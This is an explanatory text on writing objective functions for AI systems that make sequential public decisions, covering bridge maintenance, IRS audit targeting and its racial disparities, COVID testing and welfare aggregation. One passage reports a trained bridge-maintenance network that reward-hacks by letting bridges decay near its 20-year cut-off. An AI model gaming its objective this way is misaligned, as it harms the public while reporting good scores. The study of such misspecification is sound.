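# Specifying objectives for AI systems that make sequential public decisions

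## Sequential public decisions and what an objective function does

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes repeated choices, and each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. Much of government has this form. A central bank that raises its interest rate this month faces a different economy next month, partly because of the rise. If a highways agency puts off resurfacing a road, the road will be in worse shape next year. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) survey such problems in American government in *Beyond Ads* and observe that many agencies already follow what amounts to an unwritten algorithm for them.

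Mathematicians and engineers have worked on computing good choices for these problems since the 1950s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through repeated trials, has extended this work to problems too large for exact calculation. All of these methods need an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes over time so that a computer can rank courses of action. A person or a committee has to write the formula, and the computer then searches for the course of action that scores highest, whether or not the formula matches what the legislature, the agency or the public intended. Two agencies with identical data can reach opposite decisions because their formulas differ, as the example of a single bridge shows.

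### The parts of the problem

The standard mathematical model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Suppose a highways agency looks after one bridge and reviews it once a year. The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, in this case whether the bridge is in good or poor condition. The *actions* are the agency's options, such as repairing the bridge or leaving it alone. The *transition model* gives the probability of each state next year, given this year's state and action. The *reward* is the agency's score for a single year, benefits minus costs. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for every year of delay.

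"Markov" means that next year's state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant. Powell (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, defines it as all and only the information needed to decide and to model what comes next. A bridge's condition rating alone may fall short of that, because the speed at which a structure decays can depend on its age as well as its present condition. *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), which treats the upkeep of ageing infrastructure as an MDP, adds the structure's time in service to the state for this reason. Powell argues in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* that every properly modelled problem is Markovian, since a proper state contains whatever matters, but that any model of a real problem may not be, since the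 modeller may have missed something.

What comes out of the calculation is a *decision rule*, which assigns an action to every state. (Machine learning calls this a "policy", an unfortunate word when the subject is public policy.) The best rule is the one that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in year $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by the transition model's probabilities. The *value* of a state under a given rule is this sum for a process that starts in that state and follows that rule.

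As Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the sum finite when the process has no end date and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. At 0.9, a benefit of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives next year and as about 3.5 if it arrives in ten years. At 0, only the current year counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops after any given step, so 0.9 suits a horizon of roughly ten years and 0.5 a horizon of roughly two. Economists disagree about which discount factor a government should use.

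Finding the best rule by listing every possible plan is hopeless even for small problems: ten bridges, two options each and twenty years already allow $2^{200}$ plans. The usual way round this is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward from the best action now, plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The values $V(s')$ account for everything beyond next year, so if they are right, looking one year ahead is enough to choose the best action.

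### One bridge, two answers

Suppose the bridge yields benefits of 10 a year in good condition and 4 in poor condition. A repair costs 5 and guarantees the bridge will be in good condition next year. Without a repair, a good bridge becomes poor with probability 0.5, and a poor bridge stays poor.

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and try the rule "repair the bridge when it is poor, otherwise leave it". Write $V_G$ and $V_P$ for the values of a good and a poor bridge. A good bridge earns 10 this year and then has an even chance of either condition. A poor one earns 4, costs 5 to repair, and is good next year:

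$$V_G = 10 + 0.9\,(0.5\,V_G + 0.5\,V_P), \qquad V_P = 4 - 5 + 0.9\,V_G.$$

Solving the two equations gives $V_G \approx 65.9$ and $V_P \approx 58.3$. Leaving a poor bridge alone for a year instead of repairing it would give $4 + 0.9 \times 58.3 \approx 56.4$, which is less than 58.3. Repairing a good one would give $10 - 5 + 0.9 \times 65.9 \approx 64.3$, which is less than 65.9. Since neither change helps, the rule satisfies the Bellman equation, and no other rule does better.

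If the discount factor is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, then under the rule "never repair" a poor bridge earns 4 every year, which is worth 8 in total, and a good bridge is worth 16. Repairing the poor bridge would give $4 - 5 + 0.5 \times 16 = 7$, which is less than the 8 from doing nothing. A good bridge is worth 8 more than a poor one, but that gain arrives a year later and so counts as only 4, which is less than the repair cost of 5.

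| Discount factor | Rule | Value when good | Value when poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Repair when poor | 65.9 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | Never repair | 50.9 | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | Repair when poor | 15.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | Never repair | 16.0 | 8.0 |

The best rule changes at a discount factor of about 0.59. An agency with a discount factor just above that maintains its bridge indefinitely, while an agency with one just below it lets its bridge decay and never repairs it. The two agencies could have the same inspection reports, agree on every fact, including how fast bridges decay and what repairs cost, and differ only in their objectives. An engineer who saw only the two rules might well guess that one agency had better data.

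### When the numbers are unknown

The bridge calculation assumed every probability was known. Usually nobody has a reliable transition model, and the agency or its software must learn as it goes. Henderson and colleagues distinguish three versions of this task, using the example of a city with a limited yearly budget for inspecting infrastructure.

If the city wants to inspect whatever most needs repair, it faces a *bandit* problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler choosing among several machines with unknown payout rates wants to find the good ones without losing too much on the others. For the city, each machine is a project or a class of projects, such as bridges or hospitals, and an inspection earns a reward when it finds something that needs work. The aim is to minimise regret, the shortfall against the best set of inspections the city could have chosen. To do this,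 the city must balance returning to places where inspections have found problems (exploitation) against trying places it knows little about (exploration). A bandit problem leaves out any effect of today's choice on tomorrow's state.

The city might instead want a model that accurately predicts which buildings need maintenance, at the lowest inspection cost, which is an *active learning* problem. The value of an inspection is then how much it improves the model's predictions across all buildings, so inspecting a sound building can be worthwhile.

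*Reinforcement learning* fits a city that wants a maintenance schedule. Repairs change next year's conditions, so, as in the bridge example, the rule has to account for later years by minimising discounted future costs. If the transition model is unknown, the program learns from many trials, often simulated ones.

The three tasks can send the same inspectors to different places. Suppose a class of old pipes nearly always needs repair. A bandit method would keep sending inspectors to them. An active learning method would have little reason to, because the result is already predictable. A planning method might skip them this year if replacing the whole street in three years would be cheaper. Choosing a method therefore also means choosing an objective, even though it can look like a technical matter. Public bodies often have more than one of these objectives. A tax authority, for instance,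 audits both to recover money and to estimate how much goes unpaid.

The other reason to use reinforcement learning is the size of the problem. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, models just three bridges, each rated from 0 to 9, with a shared maintenance budget that refills every four years. Even this small problem has 156,579 states and about 51 million possible transitions. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems*, plan for 68,800 road segments. Without a budget, each segment could be planned separately, as easily as the single bridge. But the segments share a yearly budget, so money spent on one is unavailable for the others. Fard and Yuan train one neural network, used for every segment, to approximate the values that nobody could compute exactly.

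### Two inputs, two kinds of error

A designer has to supply an objective and a model. The model describes how the world responds to an action, and the objective describes how much each result is worth. Powell lists them as separate elements of any sequential problem and urges modellers to write both down before choosing a solution method, which he sums up as "model first, then solve".

Fard and Yuan show that an agency can use different rewards with the same model of how roads deteriorate. If it wants to minimise life-cycle cost, the reward can be minus the sum of repair costs and costs to road users. If it wants good roads, the reward can be the condition of the road next year, though the agency must still decide whether to maximise average condition over the whole plan or only condition in the final year. Data on how asphalt deteriorates can't settle these choices.

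Each input can be wrong. *Model misspecification* is a gap between the transition model and how the world behaves, and *objective misspecification* is a gap between the written objective and the intended one. In the earlier example of an agency with a discount factor of 0.9, the computed recommendation is to repair a poor bridge, and the computed value of a good bridge is 65.9.

If the model is wrong and repairs restore the bridge only 40 per cent of the time, the recommended rule delivers 45.6 from a good bridge, while never repairing delivers 50.9. Suppose instead that the model is right but the agency's objective omits the 7 that local residents and shops lose each time the bridge closes for repairs. Counting those losses, the rule delivers 44.1, and never repairing still delivers 50.9. In both cases the agency should have left the bridge alone, but the computer reports 65.9.

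Inspectors would notice the first error within a few years, because repaired bridges would still be in poor condition, and the agency could then correct its probabilities. They would not find the second error in records of bridge conditions, however long, because the bridge would behave just as the model predicted. The shopkeepers' losses would come to light only if somebody complained or went and asked. Better data and faster computers help with the first error, but they only make a system with the second error more effective at maximising the wrong sum. Where citizens disagree about what the bridge is for, there may be no agreed figure to replace that sum.

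The two inputs are linked in one way, because a reward can depend only on what the model's states and actions record. If the model doesn't record traffic diverted through a village, the objective can't count it.

Both kinds of gap appear in Gross's three-bridge simulation. The objective gives up to one point for each year in which no bridge has failed, minus a deduction for maintenance spending, and it stops counting after 20 years. Gross trained a neural network on this objective and computed a 3.5 per cent probability that some bridge would fail within the 20 years. When he changed only the date input, so that the network always received one of the plan's last four years, the probability rose to 7.5 per cent. The trained network therefore lets the bridges deteriorate near the end of the plan. Gross classes this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the formula's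 author did not intend. The test covers only one trained network, but the incentive is clear from the formula, which gives no credit for a bridge that still stands in year 21.

The model's deterioration probabilities are a separate weakness. Gross took some of them from an earlier study of bridge cables and constructed the rest, so 3.5 per cent is not an estimate for any real bridge. Real inspection data would fix that but would not change the 20-year cut-off.

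### Advising, simulating and deciding

The objective matters even when a system only advises officials. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, the US Department of the Interior uses decision-support software to help prioritise forest land for brush clearing or controlled fires. An official can reject the top item on such a list, but is much less likely to ask about an item that the scoring formula put in four-hundredth place.

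Other systems use simulation, such as rules for wildfire prevention that researchers have trained on simulated forests. The real reduction in fires is hard to observe, so the researchers designed a reward for the purpose. When strategies are compared this way, they are ranked by that designed reward.

The closest example to a system that makes decisions itself comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when one public health authority adopted a bandit method to allocate tests among neighbourhoods. The method's reward was the number of infected people found. This is a sensible measure, but it favours places where infections are easy to find, which may not be the places where a test would prevent the most illness. Officials who review recommendations before acting on them have a chance to catch this kind of mistake, if they can see what the formula leaves out.

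## Turning a legal mandate into a number to maximise

Laws give an agency duties, powers and limits, but seldom state how much of one duty it may give up for another. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, is the best-documented example of an agency that has had to work this out, because researchers have had unusual access to its records. It audits between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent of individual tax returns each year. Henderson and colleagues list some of the rules relevant to choosing which returns to audit. The tax code gives the IRS its power to examine taxpayers' records. Its internal manual refers to "statistics indicating the probability of substantial error". An act on improper payments requires a "statistically valid estimate" of the money the government pays out wrongly.

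*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, adds two more mandates. A 1998 law requires the IRS to evaluate all its employees on the fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers. In 2022 the Treasury Secretary ordered the agency not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning under $400,000. None of these texts contains anything that a program could maximise.

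### From the statute to a ranked list

Before a program can rank tax returns, somebody has to decide what makes an audit worth doing. The natural measure is the adjustment, the tax owed according to the auditor minus the tax reported. But the program has to rank returns before anyone has audited them, so it must predict either the chance of finding an error or the number of dollars an audit would bring in. The agency must also decide whether its budget is a number of audits or a sum of money.

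In a hypothetical example, an audit of tax return A has a 90 per cent chance of finding $500, and an audit of return B has a 30 per cent chance of finding $20,000. Auditing A needs only an exchange of letters and costs $23, while auditing B involves business accounts and costs $370. These costs are close to the averages that Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, calculated for simple and complex audits of one group of taxpayers.

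| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the audit finds nothing | 10% | 70% |
| Expected tax found | $450 | $6,000 |
| Expected tax found per dollar spent | $19.60 | $16.20 |

An agency that wants the fewest fruitless audits picks A. If it wants the most money from a fixed number of audits, it picks B. If it has a fixed budget, it picks A again, because $370 pays for 16 audits like A, which should find about $7,200 in total. All three objectives are reasonable readings of "enforce the tax law".

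Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, ran the same comparison on real returns. They used about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random, so that the results represent all taxpayers and not only suspicious ones. They trained models on three quarters of the data and had them select 0.644 per cent of taxpayers from the rest, which was the average audit rate of the period. Scaled up to the country, a model that predicted the chance of an error above $200 found $3.05 billion a year, and only 3.5 per cent of its audits found nothing. The same type of model, trained to predict dollars, found $10.22 billion, but 23.3 per cent of its audits found nothing. (Perfect knowledge of who owed what would have found $29.4 billion.)

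The choice of target also changes who gets audited. The model that predicted errors selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, while the model that predicted dollars selected more people as income rose. Black and colleagues suggest that the first model selected no high earners because errors on their returns are harder to predict, so few of them are rated near-certain to have errors, even though they owe the most on average.

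Black and colleagues then tried to repair the error-predicting model with standard fairness constraints. When they required it to catch non-compliant taxpayers at equal rates across income groups, revenue dropped to $0.69 billion. When they required only that audit rates never fall as income rises, revenue was $3.00 billion. Neither came close to what changing the target achieved without any constraint. It seems better to fix the objective, where that is possible, than to constrain a bad one.

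Predicting dollars is the better target, but that model's audits would cost about $500 million a year, against the roughly $125 million that Black and colleagues estimate the IRS spent. When they fixed the budget at $125 million and ranked returns by expected yield per dollar of cost, every model concentrated audits almost entirely on people with low incomes. An audit in the top tenth of incomes costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. The IRS creates part of this difference by auditing low earners by post and treating a failure to reply as an admission.

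The IRS judges the system that selects most of the tax-credit claims it audits mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. *Tax Enforcement*, an April 2024 report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer fails to reply or sends too little evidence. IRS research indicates that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, and low-income taxpayers may also be harder to reach by letter. Because the IRS plans its audits partly from past results, it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters while believing it is selecting people who underpay. The GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the rate without these cases, and the IRS agreed.

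Other agencies' records pose a similar difficulty. For example, two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores. Henderson and colleagues warn that if the reward is the number of violations found, an algorithm may send more inspections to places with strict inspectors.

### Two duties in one formula

So far the only purpose has been to find unpaid tax. But the IRS must also estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide, including on returns it never audits. It currently does this with a separate programme of about 15,000 random audits a year, each a nearly line-by-line check. These audits are expensive, and many fall on people who have done nothing wrong. But if the agency audited only suspicious returns, it would learn little about the rest, and its estimate could be badly off.

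Henderson and colleagues combine the two duties in two ways. Let $\mu_t$ be the true average adjustment across all returns in year $t$, and $\hat\mu_t$ the agency's estimate of it. Regret is again the shortfall against the best possible selection, here in tax found. The first formula is a weighted sum:

$$\min \left( \text{regret} + \alpha \sum_t \left| \hat\mu_t - \mu_t \right| \right).$$

The second maximises the tax found, subject to limits on the error of the estimate:

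$$\max\ \text{tax found} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_t] - \mu_t\right|}{\mu_t} \le \beta, \quad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_t) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every year } t.$$

The limit $\beta$ applies to bias, the error that remains on average however often the agency repeats the exercise, and $\kappa$ applies to variance, which is how much the estimate changes by chance from one repetition to the next.

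In the weighted sum, $\alpha$ is the amount of tax the agency would give up to bring its estimate of the average one dollar closer to the truth. No statute contains such a figure, and unless the head of the agency or a legislature takes an interest, whoever writes the program will probably choose it. The limits have a more public source in guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2018, which asked for unbiased estimates and a margin of error of 3 per cent or better at 95 per cent confidence. In 2021 OMB gave agencies more discretion. Somebody at the IRS would have to translate even the 2018 figure before using it in the formula, because it applies to the percentage of payments that are improper and not to the average adjustment.

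A limit is easier to defend than a weight, because an official who must give reasons for a decision can point to published guidance. But an official who sets a limit won't see how much tax revenue the last bit of accuracy costs unless somebody calculates it. Suppose the IRS loses half its auditors. Under the constrained version, it must first do whatever audits the estimate needs, so the whole loss falls on tax collection. Under the weighted sum, both the accuracy of the estimate and the tax collected would fall.

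In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test ways of serving both duties. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an algorithm choosing which returns to audit. Each year the algorithm could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later, as the IRS does with most audits. A greedy algorithm selected the returns with the largest predicted adjustments and used its predictions to estimate the average adjustment among the rest.

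Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted adjustment. It draws more often from the high bins but leaves every return some chance of selection. Because the program knows each return's chance $p_i$, it can correct for the uneven sampling. If $r_i$ is the adjustment on an audited return and $N$ the number of returns, then, leaving aside the survey weights,

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{r_i}{p_i}.$$

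A return with a 1-in-50 chance of selection therefore counts as 50 returns. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is large because one unusual return from a low bin can change it a lot.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
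| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in tax found among the top three methods are within the margin of error, so only their estimates distinguish them. Henderson and colleagues prefer their own method because, they argue, an estimate with no guarantee against bias is unacceptable for many public uses. That is a sound reason if the constraint is the right formula.

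The weighted sum gives a different answer because it penalises the size of each year's miss, whether the cause is bias or bad luck. If errors are roughly bell-shaped, the greedy method misses the true average by about 17 per cent in a typical run, and adaptive bin sampling by about 25 per cent. The greedy method also finds slightly more tax, so on these figures it scores better on the weighted sum, however large the weight. A strict limit on bias rules out the greedy method, and bin sampling passes if the limit on variance is loose enough. Which formula suits the IRS depends on what the estimate is for. Errors without bias cancel out over many years, which helps a legislature that follows the long-run trend but is little help to an official who needs this year's figure.

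The same conflict arises outside tax. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, has to both find the worst polluters and estimate how many facilities break the rules.

### Which underpayment counts

An agency that has decided to maximise dollars must still decide which dollars to count. Elzayn and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. They studied whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they had to estimate it.

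For each tax return, Elzayn and colleagues used the main filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to calculate a probability $b_i$ that the filer was Black. They started with the share of Black people in the population and updated it by how common each of these characteristics is among Black people and among others. This assumes that the three characteristics are independent of each other within a racial group, which is probably false. The results hardly changed when they used neighbourhood alone, which avoids the assumption.

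A probability is not a fact about a person, and a careless use of such probabilities can distort a comparison between groups. Elzayn and colleagues dealt with this by computing the gap in two ways that err in opposite directions. Write $Y_i = 1$ if the IRS audited return $i$ and 0 if it did not. The first estimate splits each return between the two groups according to its probability:

$$\hat D_p = \frac{\sum_i b_i Y_i}{\sum_i b_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i) Y_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}.$$

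The first estimate is too low if, among people with the same $b_i$, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to audits against $b_i$. It is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher $b_i$ more often, for example because their names and neighbourhoods are associated with lower incomes. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both conditions held.

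The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. It audited about 0.5 per cent of returns overall.

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. The IRS audits claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but that explains only part of the difference. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. A largely automatic process selects these returns without using race as an input.

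To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They selected 1.45 per cent of the randomly audited EITC claimants, whose true underpayment is known, to match the actual audit rate for this group. The selection targeted either all underreported tax or only the part that came from overclaimed refundable credits. They tested each target with a model's predictions and with perfect knowledge of the true amounts.

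| Target of selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

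With the credit target, the simulation nearly reproduces the IRS's actual gap. With total tax as the target, the gap reverses.

This happens because taxpayers make different kinds of mistake. Most large overclaims of credits involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and such errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure is one likely reason, since the rules can bar unmarried partners from claiming a child they help to support. Such an error can't involve more than the credits claimed, whereas underreported business income has no such limit. The largest underpayments come from people, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. A program that counts only credits misses most of what these people owe.

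Prediction errors widen the gap. Selection on overclaimed credits with perfect knowledge leaves a gap of 1.08 percentage points. The predictive model raises it to 1.75, and the IRS's own selection produced 1.96. One possible reason is that birth records more often lack the father's name for children whom Black taxpayers claim, which makes a valid claim harder to confirm. Better records would help reduce this part of the gap, but even perfect records would leave the part that comes from the target.

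If the IRS switched to total tax, the share of audited claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. Such audits cost the agency $369.70 on average, against $23.09 for other EITC returns, so total examination costs would rise nearly tenfold. From these averages, each audit would cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more in tax. That is a net gain for the Treasury, and Elzayn and colleagues conclude that reducing the disparity need not conflict with efficient enforcement. But the tax found per dollar of cost would fall from roughly $180 to $30, so, as with returns A and B, an agency that can't get a bigger budget has a reason to keep doing the cheaper audits. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short run, but they find that the choice of target has much the same effect on the racial gap when selection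 takes costs into account.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the IRS keeps the details of its selection program confidential. The case that the program pursued overclaimed credits is strong, but it rests on public descriptions of the program's purpose and its close match with the simulation. Second, switching to total tax would not equalise audit rates. In the simulation with predicted amounts, claimants who are not Black are audited at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. Whether that is fair depends on whether audits should follow the money owed, which we can't determine from the simulation.

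Congress requires agencies to measure improper payments, but it does not require the IRS to prioritize credits in its audits. The heavy auditing of EITC claimants dates to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration that kept the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. Through a series of administrative choices, that deal over one benefit came to determine the quantity that a program predicts.

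### What the IRS changed

Elzayn and colleagues first released their results in January 2023. In May the head of the IRS acknowledged the disparity, and in September the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own research supported the general findings. The IRS also said it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and promised to publish the results of two pilot schemes.

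TIGTA reports that a new scoring model largely replaced the old one in 2024. The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607, while its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. One of two pilots, due to start in fiscal year 2025, uses machine learning to find every kind of error in EITC claims. The other began in August 2024 and directly tests Elzayn and colleagues' suggestion by selecting returns with doubtful business expenses. These audits are done by post, which might reduce their cost.

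The pilots' stated objective is to improve audit results and reduce racial disparity. The IRS measures the results by dollars assessed, revenue protected and the no-change rate, but TIGTA found in May 2025 that it had set no target for the disparity. The IRS planned to estimate the racial make-up of audited taxpayers once most of the audits had closed, and to compare it with the earlier findings. In terms of the two formulas above, racial disparity had neither a weight nor a limit, so it could not affect which returns the program selected. The IRS believes that people with similar levels of non-compliance should face a similar risk of audit. This standard is coherent, but it does not specify whether non-compliance means total tax or credits.

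The IRS had no results from either pilot at that point. A Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), had earlier called the changes promising but lacked the data to assess their effect on the disparity.

In 2026, the loss of skilled auditors and a rising rate of credit errors both push the IRS away from the more expensive target and back towards cheap audits of credit claims. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. At the same time, the improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9 to 26.5 per cent, or about $28.1 billion, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*.

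*IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reports that audits concentrate overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle earners are the least likely to face one. Figures by income can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed. Unexamined objectives may also be a problem beyond audits. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS uses artificial intelligence for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

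### Finding cases and changing outcomes

An audit program's reward counts the existing misreporting it finds but not the people who report honestly because they fear an audit, although deterrence is one of the main reasons to audit. Two public health deployments differ on this point.

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened its borders but could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19, so it used a system named Eva to choose whom to test. Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva grouped them into types, used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each type, and allocated the day's tests across 40 points of entry. It sent most tests to types with high estimated infection rates and some to types for which it had little data, as in the bandit problems described earlier.

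Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*, estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on countries' published case rates would have. The results for the other methods are calculated, because Greece did not run them alongside Eva.

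Eva's reward was the number of infected travellers it found, much like the reward in the neighbourhood testing described earlier. This is closer to the goal than a tax adjustment is to a fair tax system, because each positive test lets officials isolate someone who might infect others. But it too does not measure how much illness each positive test prevents. An infected waiter going to work at a crowded resort counts the same as an infected guest visiting a retired couple at a remote house. The designers would have needed a model of what travellers do after they arrive to score the two differently.

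The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice, but many of them stop listening. Health workers can phone only a small number each week to encourage them. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) models each mother as a Markov decision process with two states, engaged and not engaged. A mother was engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward was one point for each engaged mother each week. The bandits are called "restless" because a mother's state can change whether or not anyone phones her.

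The program therefore has to estimate what a call would change. A call makes no difference to a mother who would keep listening without it, or to one who would not listen even with it, so the calls go to the mothers whose chance of listening would rise most over the following weeks. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 participants, this method cut drops in engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the other groups. Health workers called one of those groups in a fixed order, and those calls did little.

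An Eva-style reward, with points for finding mothers who had stopped listening, would have led the program to spend many calls on women whom a call could not bring back. But ARMMAN's reward is further from its purpose than Eva's. It counts listening for 30 seconds rather than taking iron tablets or going to a clinic, and it gives equal weight to the attention of a healthy woman and that of a woman with a dangerous pregnancy. A woman at high medical risk may get no calls if she seldom responds to them. A director who wanted to put such women first would have to write a different reward, and researchers have since tried using language models for this task.

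## Combining the welfare of many citizens

ARMMAN's reward gives one point for each mother who listens and adds up the points, which is a simple way of combining many people's interests. An objective that covers citizens' welfare more fully needs a score for how well each person is doing and a formula, called a *social welfare function*, that combines the scores into one number. Several such functions are in common use, and they can rank the same two programmes in opposite orders.

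### From individual welfare to a reward

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, put a social welfare function inside a Markov decision process. Each of the $N$ members of society has a utility function $u_i$, which gives a number to every possible state of society according to how well off that person would be in it. The reward for an action is the social welfare $W$ of the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow:

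$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; W\big(u_1(s'), \ldots, u_N(s')\big).$$

An MDP with this reward is a *social MDP*. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an autonomous system aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Because $W$ reduces each state to a single number, the Bellman equation applies unchanged. (They also prove that nearly optimal decision rules exist if the model of society is accurate enough.)

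For $W$ they use the power mean,

$$W_q = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,q} \right)^{1/q},$$

in which a lower $q$ gives more weight to people who are badly off. At $q = 1$ it is the ordinary average. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of all the scores. As $q$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the score of the worst-off person. With the average, a small gain counts the same whoever receives it. With the geometric mean, a small gain for someone at 1 counts nine times as much as the same gain for someone at 9. With the minimum, only gains for the worst-off person count.

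Suppose programme A would give three citizens welfare levels of 9, 9 and 1, and programme B would give each of them 5. A has the higher average, 6.33 against 5. B has the higher geometric mean, 5 against 4.33, and the higher minimum, 5 against 1. If welfare is combined using a power mean with exponent $q$, A ranks higher when $q$ is above about 0.29, and B ranks higher when it is below. Like the weight on accuracy in the tax formula, $q$ does not appear in any statute, and it cannot be determined from data about the three citizens.

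The choice of $q$ also affects how much information an agency needs. An agency can't ask every citizen about every possible future, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose drawing likely next states from the model and asking a random sample of people to rate them. By their bounds, 1,000 people out of a million are enough to estimate the average to within 5 per cent of the scale's range, with probability above 98 per cent. But the same sample has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including the worst-off person, so the agency will overestimate the minimum unless many others are nearly as badly off.

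### What the numbers have to mean

These calculations treat a 5 from one citizen as equal to a 5 from another, but different citizens' utility scales are not necessarily comparable. If the third citizen had used different numbers to describe the same life, the comparison of A with B could have had a different result.

| Third citizen's scores under A and B | Average, A v. B | Geometric mean, A v. B | Minimum, A v. B |
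|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5, as first reported | 6.33 v. 5.00 | 4.33 v. 5.00 | 1 v. 5 |
| 2 and 10 (doubled) | 6.67 v. 6.67 | 5.45 v. 6.30 | 2 v. 5 |
| 6 and 30 (multiplied by six) | 8.00 v. 13.33 | 7.86 v. 9.09 | 6 v. 5 |
| 11 and 15 (raised by ten) | 9.67 v. 8.33 | 9.62 v. 7.21 | 9 v. 5 |

A has the higher average, but doubling the third citizen's scale makes the two averages equal, and any larger multiple puts B ahead. Adding ten to the scale doesn't change the order of the averages, because it raises both by the same amount. Multiplying the scale never changes the order of the geometric means, but adding ten does. Either change can alter the order of the minimums.

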